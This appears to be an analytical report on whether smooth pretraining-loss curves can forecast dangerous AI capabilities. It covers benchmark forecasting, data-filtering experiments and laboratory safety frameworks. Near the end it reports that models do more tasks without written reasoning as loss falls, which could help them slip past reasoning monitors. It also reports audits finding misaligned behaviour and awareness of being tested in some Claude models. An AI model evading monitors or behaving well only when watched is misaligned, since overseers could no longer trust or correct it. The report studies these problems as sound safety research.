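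| Weight decay | Pretraining loss | Reasoning after further training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | Lowest of the three |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | Noticeably better |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | Noticeably better |

The highest and lowest losses differ by about 0.1 nats. By the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, lowering the loss that much would ordinarily take twice the computation. Yet the model with the highest loss was better at reasoning than the one with the lowest. Across the experiments, models with lower loss tended to reason better, but each group had at most ten models, too few to measure the relationship well.

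These results are compatible with those of Du and colleagues, who tested pretrained models without further training. Two models that make the same predictions on some text behave the same way on it, even if they differ internally. But further training changes the parameters, which can differ between models with identical predictions. A developer can therefore infer more from pretraining loss about what a model can do now than about what it could quickly learn. What it could quickly learn matters more for released models, because companies normally post-train models before releasing them.

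The relationship is weakest when models differ in family, size and post-training all at once. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy et al., 2026) compared 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters and various kinds of post-training. It measured each model's loss on the same sample of web text and compared it with scores on six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The average rank correlation was only 0.36. Because these models had been post-trained, the comparison does not test the relationship under the conditions where it is expected to hold. It does show that loss on general text is a weak predictor of benchmark scores across a mixed collection of finished models, which is what outside observers usually have to judge.

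### The record of forecasts

Even where loss determines ability, a forecaster has to infer the shape of the curve from weaker models. This is easiest when the score is a straight-line function of some simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. Lourie and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in an earlier study's results on 46 tasks, most or all of them standard tests, and found it in 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, fluctuated too much, showed no trend, or rose in a hard-to-extrapolate way that the paper calls breakthrough scaling.

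The 39% figure shows that a forecaster cannot assume a regular relationship between loss and score on a new task without checking it. It is not an estimate of how many abilities grow smoothly, because a noisy or falling score is hard to forecast but is not a sudden gain in ability. How a task is classified also depends on the experiment. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one study but followed a clean trend in another that offered a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a reading test, appeared to have no trend in one study because the models in that study covered too narrow a range of losses.

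*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces a specific weakness of multiple-choice tests by following how a score is calculated, using five families of models and 12 benchmarks. The calculation starts with the probability of the right answer among everything the model could write. The next stage keeps only the options on offer and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. Finally, the model is marked correct if the right option has the highest probability.

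Invented figures show what can go wrong:

| | Right option | Wrong option 1 | Wrong option 2 | Wrong option 3 | Right option after rescaling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 40% | Correct |
| Larger model | 4% | 6% | 1% | 1% | 33% | Wrong |

The probability of the right answer has doubled, but the model has gone from right to wrong because a wrong option is now more probable. Forecasting the result therefore also requires forecasting the probability of each wrong option.

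Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much this matters by calculating how closely the model's result on each question tracked training computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when they used the probability of the right answer. The share dropped to about 40% when they rescaled that probability to count only the answer options offered, and it dropped further when they used accuracy. Using the Brier score did not restore the correlation lost in rescaling. Averaging over many questions does not restore it either, because a shift of probability from one wrong option to another can change the result without any opposite shift to cancel it.

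This complicates the earlier claim that better scoring makes emergence disappear. The probability of the right answer is the smoothest quantity, but it leaves out the probabilities of the wrong answers, which accuracy also depends on. Including them makes the score harder to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together with scale, so it may be possible to forecast both. But for any given probability of the right answer, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. The paper used computation rather than loss as the horizontal axis, but the same difficulty arises with either.

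Patel and colleagues tested forecasts directly on a single training run of OLMo-3-7B, an openly released model with 7 billion parameters. They fitted curves to its first 80,000 steps and predicted its accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further on. One forecast used the loss on web text, and another used only the number of steps. For the third, they took solutions written by an expert, here a stronger model, and measured how well OLMo-3-7B predicted them token by token. They used statistics such as how often the expert's next token was among the model's top five guesses. The errors on some of the ten tests, in percentage points, were:

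| Test | From loss | From training steps | From expert solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 9.4 | 10.5 | 0.3 |
| ARC Challenge | 13.1 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| MMLU | 3.6 | 5.8 | 0.1 |
| ARC Easy | 0.1 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Average of all ten | 5.9 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

On average, the loss forecast was no better than one that ignored the loss. It failed on HellaSwag even though the curve had closely fitted the early checkpoints, so a good fit to existing models is weak evidence that a curve will hold for later ones.

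A combination of statistics from the expert solutions also helped to rank the 18 reasoning models. It had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with scores on benchmarks that Patel and colleagues had not used to choose the combination. This supports measuring loss, or something like it, on text that depends on the skill being forecast. But no single statistic worked best in every case, and the long-range forecasts come from one model on ordinary multiple-choice tests. Patel and colleagues have not tried the method on agents that carry out long tasks.

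A forecast that starts from model size has to predict the loss first, which introduces its own errors. Lourie and colleagues (2026) estimated scaling laws several times from separate samples of 128 training runs, using models of 4 million to 34 million parameters. The estimates agreed closely near the data but implied very different floors for the loss, so they diverged when extended to much larger models. Uncertainty about the floor also affected the comparison between the two versions of the transformer. The version that was worse at every size tested would eventually overtake the other if each had its own floor, but never if they shared one.

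Their advice to developers follows from this. If the training data stay the same, a developer can use loss to choose the better of two designs without knowing which abilities come with a given loss, because the design that reaches that loss with less compute also reaches those abilities with less compute. Someone trying to anticipate a dangerous capability does need to know which abilities those are, and can't learn this from loss alone.

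### What an average score can hide

Benchmark scores, like loss, are averages, so a large improvement on a small share of the questions barely changes the total. MMLU covers 57 subjects. If they had equal weight, a model that went from guessing to perfect answers in one subject would raise its overall score by only 1.3 points. A gain in a narrower skill could be too small to notice. The test set has about 14,000 questions, and if 20 of them depended on one piece of specialist knowledge, learning it would add about a tenth of a point.

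A smooth average score is no better evidence about its parts than a smooth loss is. When a model always gives its most probable answer, it gets each question either right or wrong, so every score curve consists of steps. The curve looks smooth if the model learns to answer different questions at different times, much as the Pythia models learned to copy on different prompts at different times. Combining benchmarks smooths the curve further. Schaeffer and colleagues note an earlier finding that averages over dozens of tests follow clearer trends than single tests do. Forecasts of broad averages are therefore the most likely to succeed, but those averages reveal the least about any particular skill.

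Developers can avoid the averaging by testing the narrow skill alone, but then they face the flat-line problem again. In 2022, even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance on dozens of BIG-bench tasks. Developers can use expert solutions to tell whether one model is closer to success than another. But until some model succeeds, they have no example to show how close a model must get.

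## Experiments that remove dangerous knowledge from the training data

Researchers can measure more directly how much dangerous knowledge contributes to the average loss by training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the dangerous text. If both models predict text almost equally well overall, but only one can answer questions about biological weapons, that knowledge accounts for very little of the average, and a later model could gain it without any visible change in the loss curve.

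Ideally, researchers would measure the loss of the filtered and unfiltered models on the same held-out text, including the dangerous documents. Published experiments have mostly relied on benchmark scores, or have measured the loss separately on the removed subject and on other text. Researchers can calculate the overall effect from the separate losses, by multiplying each change by its share of the text and adding the results, but they can't calculate it from benchmark scores.

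### Text about weapons

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion from a mixture richer in scientific papers and worked questions. When they filtered a model's data, they repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

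The simplest filter used a list of 6,178 technical terms taken from papers related to biological threats. It removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.42% of documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second. Much of this text was probably harmless. When the filter removed these documents only if a classifier also rated them at least 50% likely to be relevant, the share removed in the first stage fell to 0.94%.

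O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they made two stricter versions. One leaves out questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone. The other hides the options and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on either version.

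| Test | No filter | Term list in both stages | Term list, with a classifier added in the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-related questions, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Threat-related questions, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
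| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. With the options shown, their margin over guessing was 50–58% of the unfiltered model's, though some of that margin may reflect general skill at multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues gave two of the models extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice examples. Both scores rose by about two points and the gap between them stayed at about ten, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap.

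The general scores barely changed except on LAMBADA, where the two filtered models differ by nearly seven points. LAMBADA has little to do with biological threats, so small differences in the general scores are probably not meaningful.

O'Brien and colleagues compared their models on benchmarks, not on pretraining loss, so the experiment does not show how many nats removing the knowledge added to the loss. Models with similar scores on general benchmarks can still have different losses. But the models are public, so other researchers could measure their losses on the original, unfiltered web text.

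Anthropic ran a similar experiment on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to score every document for harmfulness, removed those above a threshold, and replaced them with other documents. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's margin over guessing. Scores on MMLU, prose and code did not drop significantly.

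The Anthropic team measured perplexity, a direct function of loss, but only on prose and code. It published neither an overall loss nor the share of text removed, so readers cannot calculate how much the removed text contributed to the total loss. The experiment is also a weak test because the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance and had little measurable knowledge to lose.

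Both experiments show that a model can lose much of its measured weapons-related knowledge while its general scores stay about the same. This limits the premise that loss determines ability, which has support only among models trained on the same text. Outsiders often cannot check whether two models were trained on the same text. Fortune (2025) quotes Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, as saying that the leading AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an openly released model. Two companies' models could therefore have similar losses but very different amounts of dangerous knowledge because of a filter that only the developers know about.

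### Subjects with separately measured losses

The best figures in nats come from protein models rather than language models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences, much as BERT predicts hidden words. They trained some networks on all available proteins and others on data without viral proteins.

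At 650 million parameters, filtering raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.36 to 0.44 nats and changed the loss on other proteins by at most 0.008 nats in either direction. Viral proteins made up 7,668 of the 253,870 sequences held out for validation, or about 3%. If they are about as long as other proteins, and the measured gap is typical of them, the contributions to the overall loss are:

| Part of the data | Share | Change in loss on that part | Contribution to overall loss |
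|---|---|---|---|
| Viral proteins | 3% | +0.36 to +0.44 nats | +0.011 to +0.013 nats |
| Other proteins | 97% | −0.008 to +0.008 nats | −0.008 to +0.008 nats |
| Total | 100% | | +0.003 to +0.021 nats |

Learning from viral proteins therefore lowered the model's overall loss by about 0.012 nats, and a tiny change in loss on all the other proteins could hide most of that. The effect on ability was easier to see when Maiwald and colleagues tested how well the models ranked mutations by their impact on a protein. From the smallest model to the largest, the average rank correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 with viral training data but only 0.071 without it. The improvement on other proteins was almost the same either way.

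The effect varied even among viruses. In the largest model, one viral family accounted for about 77% of the rise in viral loss, and the ability to rank mutations hardly changed for some other families. A developer who tracked only the average loss on viral proteins could miss a large change in one family.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology articles, which make up 3.7% of the tokens in English Wikipedia, and trained language models with 254 million parameters. They measured the loss on each subject and converted it into the amount of computation that an ordinary training run would need to reach it. On biology, the filtered model matched an ordinary one trained with about 5% of the computation. On general subjects such as history and culture, it was slightly better than the ordinary model, by the equivalent of about 10% more computation, because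 other articles had replaced biology in training.

Shilov and colleagues report these effects in compute rather than nats, so the change in overall loss can only be calculated by assuming a change in the loss on biology. If the loss on biology rose by 1 nat, the overall loss would rise by 0.037 nats, and a fall of 0.038 nats in the loss on everything else would cancel that rise. A filtered model could therefore have a lower overall loss than an unfiltered one while knowing far less biology.

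Another experiment confined biology knowledge to a small set of parameters and deleted those parameters after training. This raised the loss moderately on many biology tokens rather than enormously on a few. At least in this case, knowledge of a subject seems to consist of many modest improvements in prediction.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed individual medical tokens from the training data, their largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only a thirtyfold cut in computation. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable decline outside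 biology and medicine.

Rathi and Radford's classifier labelled 18% of documents as medical, and about half the tokens in those documents were actually medical. If the documents were of typical length, medical tokens made up at least 9% of the text. At that share, a rise of 0.5 nats on medical tokens would add about 0.045 nats to the overall loss, which would be easy to see. The 0.5 figure is only an illustration, because the study reports the effect of filtering as lost computation. Knowledge specific to weapons is presumably much rarer.

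In both the protein and the medical experiments, filtering had a larger effect on larger models, because larger unfiltered models learn more from the text that filtering removes. Results from small models may therefore understate how much a subject contributes to a leading model's loss.

### How quickly the knowledge arrives

Filtering experiments mostly compare finished models, so they show that a subject contributes little to the average loss but not how a model learns it. A contribution of 0.012 nats could come from thousands of facts learned one by one or from a single sudden change.

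The limited evidence suggests that models learn whole subjects gradually. In the protein experiment, the gap in viral loss widened with each increase in model size, but each model was about four times as large as the one before, so the experiment could have missed a jump between sizes. When Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models further on medical text, the loss on that text fell gradually. But a subject's loss is an average, so the models could still have learned single facts or skills abruptly.

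A model can still learn a whole subject quickly if the developer adds it late. The Wikipedia model trained without biology needed about 85 million tokens of biology text, mixed with an equal amount of other text, to match the ordinary model's loss on the subject. That is less than 5% of the original training run. The order of the training data causes such a jump, as in the invented case of Welsh translation.

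### Knowledge and the ability to cause harm

A model that knows facts about pathogens may still be unable to help someone build a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues say that WMDP-Bio does not directly measure the ability to help, which may also require skills such as interpreting images and using software tools. Shilov and colleagues relied on loss because their models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous capabilities. *DETER* (2026), which filtered medical text from the training data of models with up to a billion parameters, cautions that its results may not extend to hazardous capabilities.

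Filtering also leaves general abilities in place. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models performed well when given a passage containing the answer to each question, so they could still read and reason about a subject they had hardly encountered in training. The protein models without viral data still achieved 36% (margin of error 13% to 60%) of the improvement in ranking viral mutations that unfiltered models gained from scale, and that part must have come from other proteins.

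The boundary between dangerous and ordinary text is less clear in other fields. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking, which is closely tied to defensive security work. It also raises the possibility that models could infer dangerous knowledge from harmless text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Rathi and Radford warn that larger models might learn dangerous abilities from a few examples that slip through a filter. They point to GPT-2, which picked up some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents.

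A filtering experiment measures only the part of a dangerous capability that depends on identifiable text. A model that already has the general abilities, such as reasoning and programming, may lack only some specialised knowledge. If that knowledge helps to predict far less than 3% of the text, learning it could lower the overall loss by much less than a hundredth of a nat.

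## Dangerous capabilities measured in released models

The filtering experiments used models small enough for researchers to train twice. Nobody outside the leading companies can do that with the companies' own models, so outsiders have to rely on the losses and test scores that the companies and independent testers publish.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early public test of how far a smooth loss curve helps with forecasting. OpenAI trained smaller models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, *C*, and fitted the usual formula with a floor, L(C) = a·C^b + c. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the formula to accurately predict the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data.

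OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would pass HumanEval, a test that asks for short Python functions. It assumed that

−(average log pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

As in the earlier example of a ten-token answer, the pass rate can seem to jump even though its logarithm follows a power law that forecasters can extrapolate. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its forecast was very accurate for the one group whose results it plotted and almost as accurate for the other five, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

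The method needs a pass rate above zero, so OpenAI fitted the relationship only to problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once in many attempts. A dangerous capability that no existing model has is more like the 15 problems it left out.

The Hindsight Neglect task tests whether a model can judge a bet by what the person knew beforehand, regardless of the outcome. Earlier models had done worse on it as they grew, but GPT-4 did much better. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a further decline instead of an improvement.

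GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer in 2023 could therefore still get a fair estimate of the released model's exam results by testing the pretrained model.

### The losses that companies now publish

Until late 2026, outsiders had few published losses to compare with later models' scores. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed measuring AI's share of research, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computation, but not loss, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. OpenAI's chief scientist then published the company's losses going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Twelve days later, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's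 losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

OpenAI's pretraining loss has not fallen smoothly over calendar time. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out code. Their fit, which excludes an unreleased internal model, shows loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

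The bend need not mean the underlying scaling law broke. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research in a few months, so the bend would reflect when OpenAI trained and released its models. Plotting the same losses against training computation, as Raschka (2026) wanted in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would help to test this explanation. The measurement is also in doubt. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a concern that the chart may not correct for a change of tokeniser after GPT-4, and notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of held-out data.

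The faster fall in loss changes forecasts of when a capability will arrive. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that further transformative capabilities should be expected at about 0.68 to 0.70. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, has a loss of 0.761. Reaching 0.69 would take a little over three years at the old rate, but five or six months at the new one.

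Pachocki's window is the kind of forecast about loss that Gwern had asked for in 2021, but it does not name the capabilities. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's response that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The 0.76 figure for mathematics came after the results.

### Equal losses and unequal scores

The two companies' disclosures do let readers compare loss with general ability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on Kaplan's note, gives losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks through item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this lets the index score models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks.

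| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
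| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are not on a common scale. The index scores are not strictly comparable across companies either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

The premise that loss determines ability fails within OpenAI's models. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002, a rate of about 11,000 points per nat. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it rose by 27 points while the loss fell by 0.141, a rate of about 190 points per nat. Rounding makes the first rate very uncertain, but not enough to explain the difference. GPT-4.5 also has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index.

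The main reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and is trained to repeat whatever led to success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3. It takes place after pretraining loss has been measured, and it teaches models such as o1 and o3 to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which uses more computation per question. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect this later training or the extra computation.

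The evaluation organisation METR has suggested that the way models use this extra work may also explain why OpenAI's loss accelerated in 2026 but two broad capability indices did not. Its hypothesis, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. METR presents it as a research note that has had less review than its usual reports.

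Loss predicts index scores much better among models that one company trained close together. 机器之心 also gives figures for three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, with losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225 and index scores of 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3. Across these and the four Claude models in the table from Fable 5 onwards, the order by loss matches the order by score, except that the August model has a lower loss than its neighbour Opus 5.5 and a slightly lower score. There is no large step anywhere in the range, which covers 0.025 of loss and 16 index points. We would expect this if post-training methods change little over a few months. But a leap in one narrow skill would hardly affect such a broad index.

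### Whether any dangerous capability has a loss beside it

Testing the inference directly would require the loss and a score on a dangerous task for each of many closely spaced checkpoints from a leading model's training run. Developers could collect both. The public data instead combine loss with a general capability index, for finished models that are often months apart.

The closest evidence to a direct pairing of loss with a dangerous capability concerns oversight. Companies monitor their models partly by reading the reasoning that the models write out, so a model that can do hard tasks without writing out its reasoning is harder to monitor. According to 机器之心, Kaplan acknowledged that OpenAI had found that models could do more tasks without written reasoning as loss fell. This links loss to an ability that could help a model evade control, though doing a task without written reasoning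 is very different from concealing a plan.

Outside testers with special access face limits on what they can report. Shevlane and colleagues listed building new AI systems as one of the dangerous capabilities, and METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

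Lorica observes that models have improved at cybersecurity, as well as at reasoning and mathematics, as their loss has fallen. This is weak evidence of a fixed relationship between loss and these capabilities, because almost everything about the models improved over the same several years.

### Cyber and biology results across model generations

Evaluators have published models' scores on dangerous tasks without the models' pretraining losses. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported scores over time in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The average success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete unaided, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. In 2025 the institute tested the first model to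 complete any of its expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience.

The first two results look steady and the last looks like a step, but all three may describe the same growth. An average success rate tends to rise gradually, while the first completion of an expert-level task is always tied to a particular release. For a single developer, the size of each step depends on how often it releases a model. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every eight months, it grows by a factor of about 1.4 between releases four months apart and about 2.8 between releases a year apart.

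In biology, the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) tested models and virologists on troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for experts on questions in their own specialities. This result doesn't show how fast the capability grew, but it still poses a problem for the argument from loss, because o3's pretraining loss was almost the same as that of GPT-4o, a much weaker model by the general index.

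Even a trend across many models can be interpreted in more than one way. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, around when reasoning models arrived. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates that trend by company. OpenAI's scores began growing about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, so the change in the overall trend mostly reflected which company was ahead. Large-scale reinforcement learning is the suggested cause of both accelerations, which would make them effects of post-training.

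*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's index using only public models, only Opus models, or only the largest family available at each date. METR had argued that a single jump could not explain the data. dprkay found that a jump when Mythos, a new and larger family, arrived fitted quite well if the slope afterwards was also about 1.6 times as steep. If Anthropic had released a model halfway in size between Opus and Mythos, the same progress might have looked like a steeper slope without a jump.

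The vertical axis raises a similar problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI. Extending a model's reach from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A steady doubling of task length could hide a period of fast progress followed by a slow one, or the reverse. If the same is true of cyber tasks, the eight-month doubling is not a constant rate of improvement either. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each point is the same amount of ability, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of heat. Without such a scale, one cannot call one model a big leap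 and another a small increment.

A common unit of measurement matters less for danger than for general intelligence. A developer can measure how often a model succeeds in breaking into a given kind of network, and a rise in its success rate from 1% to 50% is large by any sensible standard.

### What a pretraining budget makes attainable

Post-training weakens the link between pretraining and ability, but pretraining computation may still limit how well a post-trained model can perform. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses results from about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026 to estimate, for each amount of pretraining computation, the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed. An S-curve in the logarithm of computation fit these scores well.

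They then fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models above the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. On those benchmarks, improvements in post-training did little over a few months to raise the scores models could reach with a given training budget. The clear exception was the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, where newer models kept scoring above the old curve.

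The gap between subjects is large when the comparison runs over the whole period:

| Estimated attainable score, models with 13 billion parameters | Earliest models | Latest models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 15% | 52% |

These figures hold the number of parameters fixed, not the training computation. Developers have tended to train small models on more and more text, so some of the gain comes from pretraining. But Zhang and colleagues also compared pretrained models directly with post-trained ones. The pretrained models were already near the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and following instructions.

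None of the six benchmarks measures a dangerous capability, but the pattern suggests where a pretraining measure might be more useful. Recalling facts about pathogens resembles answering MMLU-Pro questions, so a developer could expect post-training to add relatively little. Finding a way through an unfamiliar computer network is more like solving mathematics problems, because a model can practise it, check the outcome and learn from success. The pretraining budget is a much weaker predictor of the finished model's performance on such tasks.

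Training computation is also becoming a worse proxy for loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capability in recent years, so a model's total training computation is a much worse measure of its ability than its loss is. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single run, though it would still need enormous computation for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

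### Test intervals in safety frameworks

Several companies built a version of the inference into their safety policies. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these policies name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, and set out how and when the developer will test for them. The timing of the tests depends on how smoothly capabilities grow, because a developer that tests too rarely could train a model well past the danger point before finding out.

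The early frameworks set the interval between tests in effective compute, the amount of training computation that older methods would have needed to produce an equally good model. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase, including during a training run. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for a sixfold one. The last column below applies each interval to the invented task from the discussion of discrete steps, where success rises from 10% to 90% over a tenfold increase in scale.

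| Framework | Increase in effective compute between tests | Other trigger | Largest change in success between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 times | A major algorithmic breakthrough | 34% to 66% |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | Every three months | 21% to 79% |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | Every three months of fine-tuning progress | 15% to 85% |

Anthropic's policy proposed to track effective compute through measures such as the loss. Its safety margin required warning tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, so that a model could not become dangerous unnoticed during a fourfold increase between tests. The reasoning is sound if abilities grow gradually as loss falls, but a fixed margin does not guarantee a warning if an ability is a steep function of loss. By the exponent from the 2020 scaling study, four times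 the compute lowers a loss of 2 nats by about 0.13, which is enough to include more than 25,000 new skills that each lower the loss on one token in a million by 5 nats.

The additional triggers in the table allow for new abilities that come from sources other than pretraining. Anthropic went further in its October 2024 revision. It kept the fourfold figure but tied it to performance on automated tests in the relevant risk areas, and it required a new assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities.

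Laws have relied on a cruder measure, the amount of computation used in training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that rules for advanced AI in several jurisdictions largely assume that greater capability comes from scaling up pretraining, just as companies were turning to reasoning at run time. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and according to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's recent models used less than that in a single run. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵.

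### Proposals to limit the loss

Pachocki proposed using the loss curve more directly, by having companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor their models had reached an agreed milestone. He argued that loss sums up broad ability in one number, does not saturate as benchmarks do, and is available before the potentially risky stage of reinforcement learning begins. He also expected it to give early warning of abilities that nobody had yet tested for.

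That last argument is another version of the inference from smooth loss curves. It works best for broad abilities. If a model's loss has fallen sharply, its developer has good reason to expect a more capable model and to test it more thoroughly before training it further. A small fall is no reason to test less, because a rare skill contributes little to the average loss.

Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objected to basing a limit on it. A cap set between 0.876 and 0.902 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Customers do not pay for low loss, so companies could also make their losses look worse at almost no commercial cost, for instance by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of training. And a cap on pretraining would push developers towards smaller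 models with more intensive reinforcement learning, where a single badly designed reward can teach bad behaviour. As preliminary evidence, Kaplan cited automated audits of four recent Claude models, in which those with stronger pretraining showed misaligned behaviour less often. The strongest of them was also the most likely to show awareness that it was being tested, which makes its good result harder to interpret.

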